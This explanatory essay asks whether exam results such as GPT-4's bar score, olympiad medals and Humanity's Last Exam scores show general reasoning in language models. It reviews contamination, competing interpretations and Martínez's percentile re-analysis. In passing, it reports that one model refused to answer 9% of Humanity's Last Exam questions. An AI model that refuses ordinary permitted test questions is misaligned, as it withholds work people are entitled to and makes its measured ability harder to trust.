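# Do exam scores show that language models reason better in general?

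## The claims, the ways to read them, and what each reading predicts

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. During pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Later, during reinforcement learning, the model produces solutions to set problems, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the steps behind high-scoring solutions more likely. Pre-training text covers most school subjects and includes solved exercises, but someone has to choose the problems for reinforcement learning.

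Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They write some benchmarks for models and borrow others from tests for people, such as university finals, bar exams and mathematics competitions. The borrowed tests are attractive because readers already know what a good result means for a person. Since 2023 developers and commentators have used them to say that a model has reached the level of a high school student, a law graduate or a PhD.

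### Three claims

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, made one of the more careful comparisons. In February 2023 they gave ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, their own exam on algorithms and data structures at the University of Tübingen, which about 200 undergraduates were also taking. They copied its answers by hand onto an ordinary exam sheet and mixed it in with the students' sheets. Ten teaching assistants, who didn't know about the experiment, graded one exercise each. ChatGPT got 20.5 points out of 40, with a pass mark of 20, and the students averaged 23.9. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, Bordt and von Luxburg repeated the test, and GPT-4 got 24 points. Its graders used the same marking scheme but knew whose answers they had, so this score is an estimate.

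Bordt and von Luxburg concluded that GPT-4 was on par with their average student on this exam, but they warned against concluding more. Many similar exercises are available online with solutions, so a model could pass without the understanding of computer science that they would expect from a person who passed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, went much further in June 2024. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness*, he compared successive models to children of increasing age. GPT-2 (2019) was roughly a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences. GPT-3 (2020) was an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 (2023) was a "smart high schooler". He relied on exam results for the GPT-4 comparison. According to OpenAI's published percentiles, GPT-4 beat the vast majority of high schoolers on tests including the SAT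 and Advanced Placement exams. In a footnote, he denies that the tests were in the training data.

His argument relies on this scale. Developers had used several thousand times more computing power to train GPT-4 than GPT-2. He reasoned that if this increase took models from preschool level to the end of high school, another increase of similar effect should take them about as far again, and lead by 2027 to models that can do the work of an AI researcher.

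OpenAI made the PhD comparison when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, though its written wording is milder than the headlines. In a passage about tone, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) says that, after work to reduce flattery, using the model should feel like chatting with a helpful friend with "PhD-level intelligence". The announcement also promises "expert-level intelligence", calls GPT-5 "much smarter across the board", and says its benchmark results reflect this. Among those results, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on a 2025 high school mathematics competition, and the more expensive GPT-5 pro scored 88.4% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

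Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger claim in a briefing that the BBC reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* (2025). He said that GPT-3 had felt to him like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, and that GPT-5 was the first to feel like "a PhD-level expert" in any topic. The same report quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who said that such systems only mimic human reasoning and suspected that the launch was mostly marketing.

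### School grades as a unit of measurement

Altman compares GPT-3 to a high school student, while Aschenbrenner compares it to an elementary school student, though both had worked at the company that built it. Their disagreement mostly shows that nobody has said what it means to place a model at a school level.

Mental age, a concept from psychology, is an older version of the idea. A child's mental age is the age at which the average child gets the same test score. It is a rough guide to what else the child can do because many abilities grow together in children, though how well it works depends on which ability the test measures. Critics of the school-grade scale deny that models' abilities grow together in the same way. Kannegieter pointed out in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that a typical high schooler cannot write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted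 not to invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend glue as a thickener for pizza sauce. GPT-4-era models had the opposite profile. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same complaint in *AGI by 2027?* (2024), writing that GPT-4 did some things better than a smart high schooler and some worse, but did very few reliably.

On the Tübingen exam, for example, GPT-3.5 wrote a very good answer on dynamic programming, which the students tended to find hard. It did badly at drawing graphs and tracing the steps of standard algorithms, which were among the students' easiest exercises. GPT-4 later scored its 24 points despite getting zero on two of the ten exercises. A model can therefore get an average total with answers very unlike an average student's, and the label "average student" leaves out that difference.

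Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection. He called the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and granted that GPT-4 was uneven. But he argued that "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there" and that models fail for incidental reasons, because they lack tools, memory of the job, or time to think before answering. He called removing these obstacles "unhobbling". This may well be right for some failures, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since a defender can blame almost any failure on such an obstacle. A fair test would give the model the missing tool or extra time, without teaching it anything about the subject, and see whether the failure goes away.

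### Three readings of a rising score

Suppose a new model scores far higher than the last one on a law exam. On the **general reading**, the score rose because one underlying ability improved, and that ability also improves performance on tasks unrelated to law. Aschenbrenner's scale depends on this reading, or something close to it, because he draws conclusions about an engineer's work from exam results.

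On the **narrow reading**, the score reflects memory of exam-like questions or practice on them, which carry over little to other tasks. The crudest form of memory is contamination, where the training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. Practice can raise scores even when all the test questions are new. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every past problem and learns every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models resemble the first student, only more so.

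The **piecemeal reading** is that models improve at many real tasks at once because developers train them separately for law, medicine, coding and spreadsheets, and each effort improves performance in its own area. Sutskever also supplied a mechanism for this. He had heard that companies employ teams that keep adding new reinforcement learning problems to the training mix, and he thought that these teams take inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the benchmarks on which they want the next model to do well.

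In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI compared the general and piecemeal readings in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, developers can only raise a single ability, and everything improves with it. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes unrelated work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. The history of AI has examples that look like each. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models, trained only to predict web text, overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. Epoch observes that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

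### The 2024 debate about general reasoning

An argument on LessWrong, an online forum long interested in AI risk, shows how people tested these readings against the evidence. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, posted in June 2024 by a member who writes as eggsyntax, defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, in novel situations. It contrasts Aschenbrenner's view with that of François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC visual puzzles and had just helped launch a $500,000 prize for solving them. Chollet held that language models cannot reason about novel problems at all. He argued that they seem to because their training data contains so many problems that they can nearly always match a new one to an old one.

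Eggsyntax did not know who was right. GPT-4 did a great deal that looks like reasoning, and people who predicted that language models would never do certain things had often been wrong. But models did surprisingly badly at ARC, at scheduling meetings, and at "blocksworld", a planning puzzle about rearranging coloured blocks. When researchers replaced the ordinary words in the block puzzles with unrelated or made-up ones, scores dropped to almost nothing, as one would expect if the models had been relying on familiar examples.

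The post also gives a rival explanation from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that models might be reasoning, but unreliably. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 15-step task without error only 46% of the time (0.95 to the power of 15). On this account, plans fail because of errors in individual steps, and better models will fix the problem. Eggsyntax gave a 65% chance that the current approach, with tools and supporting software, would reach original AI research.

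Four months later the estimate went up to 80%. OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and researchers known for their scepticism had tested it on the block puzzles. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the plain versions, up from 57.6% for the best earlier model, and 52.8% of the obfuscated versions, up from at most 4.3%. Its ARC score of about 21% was more than double that of GPT-4o, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by then reached the same level. A commenter had already discredited the scheduling evidence by finding that the paper behind it was full of errors.

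Eggsyntax gave most weight to the obfuscated puzzles, which is reasonable because a model can't get much help from familiar wording once it is removed. Scores were still 45 points lower on the disguised puzzles than on plain versions of the same problems. Some of that gap may come from dependence on wording, and some from the disguise itself, which eggsyntax thought was confusing enough to defeat many human readers too. The result counts against the narrow reading far more than the piecemeal one, since a model can get better at planning puzzles without getting better at anything unlike them.

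One commenter argued that success on toy problems does not carry over to the world, because people have already simplified everything a language model sees by putting it into words. Another questioned the human standard, pointing out that psychologists have long known of logic puzzles that most people get wrong, and that people get by less through error-free deduction than by noticing, somewhat better than chance, when they are right. If that counts as general reasoning in people, a test that requires near-perfect steps from a model measures something other than general reasoning.

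Eggsyntax later declared the question answered "to my satisfaction" on the index page of the series, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, and was 80% confident that language models, if progress continues as expected, will do most cognitive tasks as well as most people. Looking back in December 2025, eggsyntax found that the evidence for general reasoning had become much stronger, and accused the best-known sceptics of moving the goalposts. Eggsyntax also conceded in that note that nobody has a good account of which tasks lie outside a model's training data. Deciding whether a task is "novel" therefore remains partly a matter of judgement.

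### Ability and difficulty in one formula

Specialists in testing have a compact way to state what separates the readings. An item response model is a formula that gives the chance of a correct answer from the taker's ability and the question's difficulty. A common version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the taker and b the difficulty of the question, both on the same scale. The letter a stands for discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success climbs as ability passes difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. When θ equals b the chance is exactly one half. With a = 1, a taker one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a taker one unit below it 27% of the time. With a = 2, one unit above is already enough for 88%. (The formula ignores lucky guesses, which on a four-option question give a floor of 25%.)

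Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same curve to AI, replacing the question with a whole benchmark and θ with a single capability number for each model. They say that a single number cannot capture what models can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. Adding the same amount to every θ and every b changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero, and they arbitrarily set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero. A fitted θ therefore does not correspond to a school grade, such as tenth grade.

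Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of three questions correctly, one in mathematics, one in law and one about scheduling, all with a = 1. On the general reading, a single θ governs all three, so if the next version raises it by one unit, each chance rises to 73%, even on the scheduling question, which nobody trained for. On the piecemeal reading, the model has a separate θ for each subject, so raising the mathematics θ by one unit leaves law and scheduling at 50%, and the developer must improve those separately. Contamination lowers b for a particular question, and only for models that have seen it, without changing any θ. This breaks the formula's assumption that a question is equally hard for every taker of the same ability. Practice on exam-like questions raises a θ that covers little beyond such questions.

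This also explains why Epoch's two worlds look alike in the scores. If a developer raises three separate abilities by one unit each every year, a single number will describe the yearly scores perfectly. To tell the two worlds apart, someone has to improve one ability and check whether the others change, or find a task that no developer has targeted.

### What each reading predicts

The table gives the predictions for five kinds of test and for real work. The third row is about transfer, which means improvement on tasks that differ from those practised.

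| Evidence | General reading | Narrow reading | Piecemeal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, written after the model's training | Scores stay about the same | Scores fall if memory produced them; they hold if practice did and the format is familiar | Scores hold in subjects that developers train for |
| Altered questions (new names, numbers or wording, or an irrelevant detail) | Small drops, about as large as for able people | Large drops, which grow with distance from the familiar version | Small drops where training covered such variants, large ones elsewhere |
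| Training on one subject | Unrelated subjects improve too | Only similar questions improve | The subject improves as a whole; the others barely move |
| Correlations across models | One dimension dominates, even on tasks that no developer targeted | Exams go together, but go only weakly with other tasks | One dimension dominates on targeted tasks; the rest follows each developer's priorities |
| Unfamiliar tasks that need no schooling | Scores rise along with exam scores | Scores stay low while exam scores rise | Scores stay low until developers train for the task, then jump |
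| Real work | Broad gains across occupations, once models have the tools and context | A lasting gap between exam results and useful work | Gains occupation by occupation, wherever developers invest |

No row settles the question by itself. New questions are a good test for memorisation but a poor one for anything else, because Sutskever's over-practised student would pass them. Training a model on one subject and testing it on others comes closest to raising one θ and observing whether the others change. Correlations are weakest at separating the general reading from the piecemeal one, the distinction that matters most here, unless the benchmarks include tasks that nobody trained for. Epoch proposed looking for such a task, free of contamination and unusual in what it measures, but named two obstacles. Outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure what is unusual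 for it. Also, a new test that the best models fail attracts far more attention than one they pass, so the well-known tests may make models look less general than they are.

Each reading can also be true to a degree. Training in mathematics might help a lot with physics, a little with law and not at all with drawing. An exam score might come partly from memory, partly from practice and partly from an ability that carries over to other tasks.

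The readings make different predictions about how well models will do real work and how much it will cost to improve them. On the general reading, a developer who improves a model at mathematics and code also gets some improvement in accounting at no extra cost, and Aschenbrenner's remote worker can be built without training it for each job. On the piecemeal reading, as Epoch puts it, developers must pay for every percentage point. Models could still come to do most jobs if the investment lasted, but trades with few customers or little recorded data would come later. The narrow reading predicts what Sutskever described as a puzzle in 2025, that models did very well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. A lag by itself is weak evidence, though, because firms can be slow to adopt a tool that works.

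Research is a better test than most jobs because the answers to open questions are not in the training data. If a model proves an open conjecture using ideas unlike those in past exercises, neither memory nor exam practice explains the proof. But developers also train models heavily on mathematics, with problems whose answers a computer can often check. A proof is therefore strong evidence against the narrow reading in mathematics, but it does not show whether the same model has become better at planning a clinical trial or settling a contract dispute.

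## The exam scores and how they were turned into percentiles

Aschenbrenner's high-schooler comparison relies on a table in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The table gives the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 34 tests, nearly all written for people. For most of them it also estimates a percentile, which is the share of human takers who scored lower. A selection, with percentiles in brackets:

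| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (licence to practise law) | 213 of 400 (about 10th) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT (entry to law school) | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| SAT Math (entry to college) | 590 of 800 (about 70th) | 700 of 800 (about 89th) |
| GRE Quantitative (entry to graduate school) | 147 of 170 (about 25th) | 163 of 170 (about 80th) |
| GRE Verbal | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) |
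| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced high school course) | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| US biology olympiad, 2020 semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| AMC 10 (mathematics contest, up to tenth grade) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
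| AMC 12 (the harder contest, up to twelfth grade) | 30 of 150 (4th–8th) | 60 of 150 (45th–66th) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 260 (below 5th) | rating 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 did better on most of the exams, but the gains varied widely. Its score rose 80 percentile points on the bar exam and did not change on GRE Writing. Of the 15 AP exam scores, nine rose and six stayed the same. Three of those six were already at the maximum of 5, but both English exams stayed at 2, which is a failing grade at most colleges.

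If a single ability governed every exam, we would expect some improvement on all of them. Coarse scales partly explain why some scores didn't improve, since a model can write noticeably better essays and still get a 4 out of 6. On Codeforces, the models solved nothing in about half of the simulated contests, so the average rating is close to the floor and is a poor measure of the differences between them.

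The AMC results look the strangest, because GPT-4 did far better on the harder contest. Each AMC paper has 25 questions with five options, and a correct answer earns six points, so pure guessing gives 30 points on average. GPT-4 scored exactly 30 on the AMC 10 and 60, the equivalent of ten correct answers, on the AMC 12. That gap of five questions is only about one and a half times what chance alone would typically produce, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from it. When OpenAI ran the same papers without showing GPT-4 the images, the AMC 10 score rose by the equivalent of one question and the AMC 12 score fell by two.

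### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used either the most recent publicly available official past papers or practice exams it bought from 2022–2023 study guides. It says it did no training specifically for these exams. Where it found exam questions in the training data, it scored the exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

OpenAI used two exam papers for most multiple-choice sections. Staff adjusted the instructions on one, then ran GPT-4 once on the other for the final score, which kept them from tuning the method to the scored test. The prompt opened with several solved questions and their explanations. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for each new question and chose a letter. It had one attempt at essays and other written questions. One or two contractors with relevant grading experience marked the formal essays, and OpenAI marked the other written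 answers against official guidelines.

In the written sections, OpenAI described any diagrams in words, which helped GPT-4 because it didn't have to read a graph as a student would. OpenAI converted raw marks to final scores approximately, using an SAT chart from a test-preparation site and AP calculators from a study site that used point values from 2019–2020. The scores are reasonable estimates of what an examiner would have awarded, but no examining board issued any of them.

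OpenAI also compared GPT-4 before and after the last stage of its training, which used human ratings to turn the model into an assistant. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI concluded that the exam ability came mainly from pre-training. Sutskever's explanation, that teams add reinforcement learning problems modelled on benchmarks, may fit later models, but it can't account for much of GPT-4's record. The piecemeal reading could still hold for GPT-4, because the comparison doesn't rule out practice on solved exercises during pre-training.

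### The 90th percentile on the bar exam

The bar exam result was the most famous number in the table, but it was the only percentile for which OpenAI gave no source. Outside collaborators ran the exam for OpenAI and described it in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated as a draft in March 2023.

The Uniform Bar Exam takes 12 hours. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest come from six essays and two longer tasks in which the candidate drafts a document from a supplied file of facts and law. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68% for human test-takers. It did best in contracts (88.1%) and worst in civil procedure (61.1%), and fell below the human average in constitutional law and torts. The team gave it 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays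 and 56 for the drafting tasks, for a total of 297, though OpenAI's table lists 298. Most states that use the exam set the passing score at 270 or lower.

The draft mentioned a percentile only in a footnote, which said that a chart from a recent sitting would put GPT-4's score near the 90th. Illinois Tech, Katz's university, soon dropped the hedging in its press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), which put the model in the 90th percentile. Bucerius Law School, where Katz also works, put the same result in the top 15% in *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on GPT-4 evaluation paper*.

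Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the 90th percentile figure. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. Illinois used to publish percentile charts for its own, similar exam, and on the February 2019 chart a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

February is an odd month to choose because most law graduates take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 people who took the exam in February 2021 were repeating it. Repeaters score much lower, so the same score earns a higher percentile in February. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and about 282 on a July chart. Martínez therefore looked up GPT-4's score on the July 2018 chart, where it was at about the 68th percentile.

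Even July includes people on a second or third attempt, about 23% of takers nationally. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with people taking the exam for the first time, but no chart exists for them, so he estimated one. First-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the essay half to have about the same average and spread, so he took the average total to be twice that, 287.6. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from New York's pass mark and the share of first-time takers who reach it. If x is the pass mark, μ the average and z the number of standard deviations between them, the standard deviation is

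σ = (x − μ) / z

The percentiles that he reports imply a σ of about 34.5 points. GPT-4's position then follows:

(298 − 287.6) / 34.5 = 0.30

A score 0.30 standard deviations above the average of a bell curve is higher than about 62% of the group's scores, the same percentage Martínez gives for first-time takers.

Some of those people never became lawyers because they failed. To compare GPT-4 with those who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270. That cutoff is 0.51 standard deviations below the average, and 30.5% of first-time takers fall under it, which leaves 69.5%. GPT-4 beat 61.8% of all first-time takers, so those it beat who also passed make up 61.8 − 30.5 = 31.3% of first-time takers. Dividing 31.3 by 69.5 shows that GPT-4 beat 45% of those who passed.

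Martínez's text and main table give the 45th percentile, but the abstract gives about the 48th, which is the figure for a score of 300 in his longer table. News reports and later papers may quote either. A difference of two points on the exam changes the percentile by three points here because so many people score close to the middle.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and drafting |
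|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois takers, February | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| Illinois takers, July | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| Those who passed | about 45th | about 69th | about 15th |

Martínez combines a national average with a pass rate from New York, so his estimate of the spread of scores could be wrong. An error there would matter little for first-time takers, because any standard deviation between 30 and 40 points puts GPT-4 between the 60th and 64th percentiles. The essay figure for people who passed is less reliable. Martínez treated everyone with fewer than 135 essay points as having failed, although a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. He concedes that this assumption is implausible but argues that the errors average out over the two halves of the exam. The comparison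 still leaves out some lawyers who wrote worse essays than GPT-4, so the 15th percentile is probably a little too low.

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism in Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called the 90th percentile conservative because they had set aside GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which they thought had set law students back. Neither reason addresses the repeat takers. Most of the people in a pre-pandemic chart could still have failed the exam the previous July. OpenAI's response had even less substance. Turner reports in *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* that a spokesperson pointed to the line in the technical report that says OpenAI's collaborators ran the exam.

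The improvement over GPT-3.5 remains after these adjustments. Martínez's method also lowers GPT-3.5's percentile, from the 10th to about the 2nd among first-time takers. The two models' scores differ by 85 points, or about two and a half standard deviations, whichever group of test takers one uses.

### Who graded the essays

All of these percentiles depend on the 298-point score being correct. Martínez reran the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original result. The essays, however, were graded by two members of the original team, a law professor and a practising attorney. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that state bars publish and agreed on scores, which averaged 4.2 out of 6.

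Martínez found three departures from official grading. The team reported no scoring guide, and nobody knows what marks the published good answers received. The graders had no reported training in marking bar exams. They also knew whose work they were reading, whereas official graders first mark 30 sample essays blind to make sure they agree with one another. Bordt and von Luxburg avoided this last problem in Tübingen by hiding ChatGPT's first exam among the students' sheets.

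Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not replicate the official process. They say they graded conservatively and that other lawyers gave a selection of the answers the same scores or higher. They also put all the answers online for readers to judge. But they made the task slightly easier by giving GPT-4 one sub-question at a time and sometimes lightly rewording it.

The conversion from grades to points is also doubtful, because it appears to use a straight percentage. A grade of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and GPT-4's 84 and 56 points are exactly 70% of the 120 and 80 available. Real examiners scale essay grades to the multiple-choice results of the people who sat the exam, so a straight percentage might be close to the official figure, but there is no reason to expect it to match.

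Small errors in grading the essays can change their percentile substantially. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4's essays deserved nine points fewer, they would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th. GPT-4 would still have passed, because its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark and only a very large error in the essay grade could change that. There is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but poor evidence for any exact rank.

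A medical exam avoids some of these difficulties because every question has a fixed answer. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, published in 2024, reports the models' results on three written German medical licensing exams. GPT-4 got 796 of 937 questions right (85%) and passed all three exams. GPT-3.5 got 58% and passed one. Medical students averaged 76%, and the pass mark was around 60%. GPT-4 therefore scored nine percentage points above the average student, but these figures are not enough to work out its percentile. The spread of 18 percentage points given beside the students' average appears to describe how much the questions varied in difficulty rather than how much the students varied in skill.

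### Olympiad gold in 2025

By 2025 the exams in OpenAI's table had become too easy to distinguish the best models, so attention moved to the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics competition for high school students. Contestants must write full proofs for six problems. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six, just enough for a gold medal.

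A medal is also a rank, and it depends on that year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) looked at the difficulty ratings of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, whose scale runs from 5 for the easiest olympiad problems to 50 for those he calls "brutal". The five problems that the models solved in 2025 were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, and neither model even found the right answer. An olympiad normally has two hard problems of more ordinary difficulty, but in 2025 no problem was rated between 25 and 50, the range where a new ability would have shown up.

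AI systems had already reached this level. That May, Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. In 2024, AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that writes computer-checkable proofs, had solved a problem rated 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, solved the problem rated 25 when testers let it produce many solutions and pick the best.

Epoch AI saw progress in reliability. The experimental models had one submission each and produced five proofs without a logical gap, even though no program can check a proof written in ordinary language. Their proofs were mostly the obvious ones. For the easiest problem, about lines covering a triangle of points, the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show something a person can see, that removing one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind.

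The argument was only about what one set of problems could reveal, and other tests soon showed that the models could do more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. It also announced a proof, found with the model's help, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240.

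### Humanity's Last Exam

Another response to saturated exams was to write a harder exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and all the questions have short, checkable answers. According to the paper, models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and such tests could no longer distinguish between them.

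Early on, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 about 8%. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that the organisers first tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model got right. Scores therefore started near zero by design. Even a new model no better than the old ones would have gained a little by making different mistakes.

Scores have risen far too much since then for that to be the main reason. The exam's creators thought a model could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and they were only slightly early. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives the record on 12 February 2026 as 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. By September, OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, Claude Opus 5 at 63.6% and Astra at 57.2%.

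The models behind those three scores could use tools such as web search, but the models tested at launch could not. A summary of Anthropic's own tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up on one. Since GPT-4o scored its 2.7% without tools, the fairer comparison is with 56.8%, which is still a very large increase in under two years.

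Tools are part of the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and use during a test. Other test conditions also affect scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports 53% for Claude Fable 5, although the model refused to answer 9% of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 55.5% in a set-up where an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. OpenAI's page lists 63.8% for Fable 5 with tools. The first and last scores are nearly 11 percentage points apart, enough to be mistaken for the scores of two different models.

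The order of the models also changes from test to test. Astra is more than six points behind Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it leads by 97.6% to 73.2% on the FrontierMath tier. If a single level of ability determined each model's scores, only noise or test conditions could reverse the order, and a 24-point gap seems too large for either to explain. Humanity's Last Exam relies much more on obscure knowledge than the FrontierMath tier does, which is a simpler explanation.

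Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists Humanity's Last Exam as a legacy test and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index. Exams written for people no longer appear in launch announcements. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists graphs from OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 in November 2026. They cover office work, coding, legal work and science, but none shows results from a bar exam or a college entrance test.

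### What a percentile can and cannot say

A percentile is the share of a particular group that scored lower on a particular test. GPT-4's 298 points were at the 90th, 68th, 62nd or 45th percentile depending on the group, and none of these is an arithmetic error. The right group depends on the claim. First-time takers are the natural comparison for the claim that GPT-4 is "as good as a new law graduate". The claim that it is "as good as a lawyer" would require a comparison with people who passed, and even that would cover only the exam.

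The same grade can also correspond to very different percentiles on different exams. GPT-4 got a 4 in both AP Chemistry and AP Calculus BC. That put it at the 71st percentile or above in chemistry, but possibly as low as the 43rd in calculus, because so many students in that course do well. An AP percentile compares a student with others who chose the subject, not with high schoolers in general, so percentiles from different AP exams can't be averaged into a school grade.

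Percentiles also distort the size of a gain. In Martínez's table for first-time bar takers, going from 290 to 300 points adds 11 percentile points, while going from 350 to 360 adds two. A model whose score rises steadily will therefore seem to improve quickly in the middle of the range and slowly near the top. Raw scores are usually more informative for measuring progress between two models.

The percentile also depends on how the test is run. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice bar questions with only a request to answer, and again with detailed instructions and solved examples. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 79.5%, which moved the same model from the 64th percentile of first-time takers to the 87th. People prepare for exams too, so it isn't obvious which result is the fair one, but readers need to know the test conditions to interpret either percentile.

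A single sitting also doesn't show whether a model would do as well if it took the exam again. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the top five models got 96% to 98% of elementary questions right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer whole groups of related questions correctly every time.

The hardest tests have no percentiles because no comparable group of people has taken them. They have only a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions. For Humanity's Last Exam, Live Science reports a baseline of around 90% for experts answering questions in their own fields. A chemist who gets 90% on the chemistry questions would presumably do badly on the ones about ancient languages, so a model that scores 65% overall may well outscore every living person on the full exam and still lose to a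 specialist in each subject. That model would be above "PhD level" if the phrase means the score one PhD would get on the whole exam, but below it if the phrase means the scores of PhDs who each answer in their own field.

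## What an exam result shows about a person and whether it carries over to a model

An exam score records a small sample of behaviour, and it is valuable only if it supports conclusions about a larger domain. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* quotes Daniel Koretz, a Harvard professor of educational assessment, who calls this perhaps the most fundamental principle of achievement testing. A law school, for example, uses an applicant's test score to predict how the applicant will cope with three years of cases that weren't on the test.

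Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. It can differ between populations, and critics of the exam comparisons think that the exams have high construct validity for people but very little for language models.

### Why exams work for people

Exam candidates normally haven't seen the questions and can't memorise enough solved problems to cover everything an examiner might ask. Someone can learn hundreds of legal rules by heart without being able to follow a legal argument, but a law exam applies those rules to new stories, so candidates have to work out many answers on the spot. The SAT seems to demand similar work. *Not All Factors Contribute Equally to European-American and Hispanic Students’ SAT Scores* reports that working memory, the capacity to hold and process information at the same time, strongly predicts SAT scores, and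 recalling memorised answers wouldn't need much working memory.

People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests, and psychologists call the one found in people *g*. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* (Wai, Brown and Chabris, 2018) cites a correlation of 0.82 between SAT scores and *g* among 917 people who had also taken a set of US military aptitude tests. For the ACT, the other main American college entrance test, the correlation was 0.77 among 1,075 people. *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn* (Frey, 2019) gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 across SAT studies, depending on the sample and the definition of intelligence.

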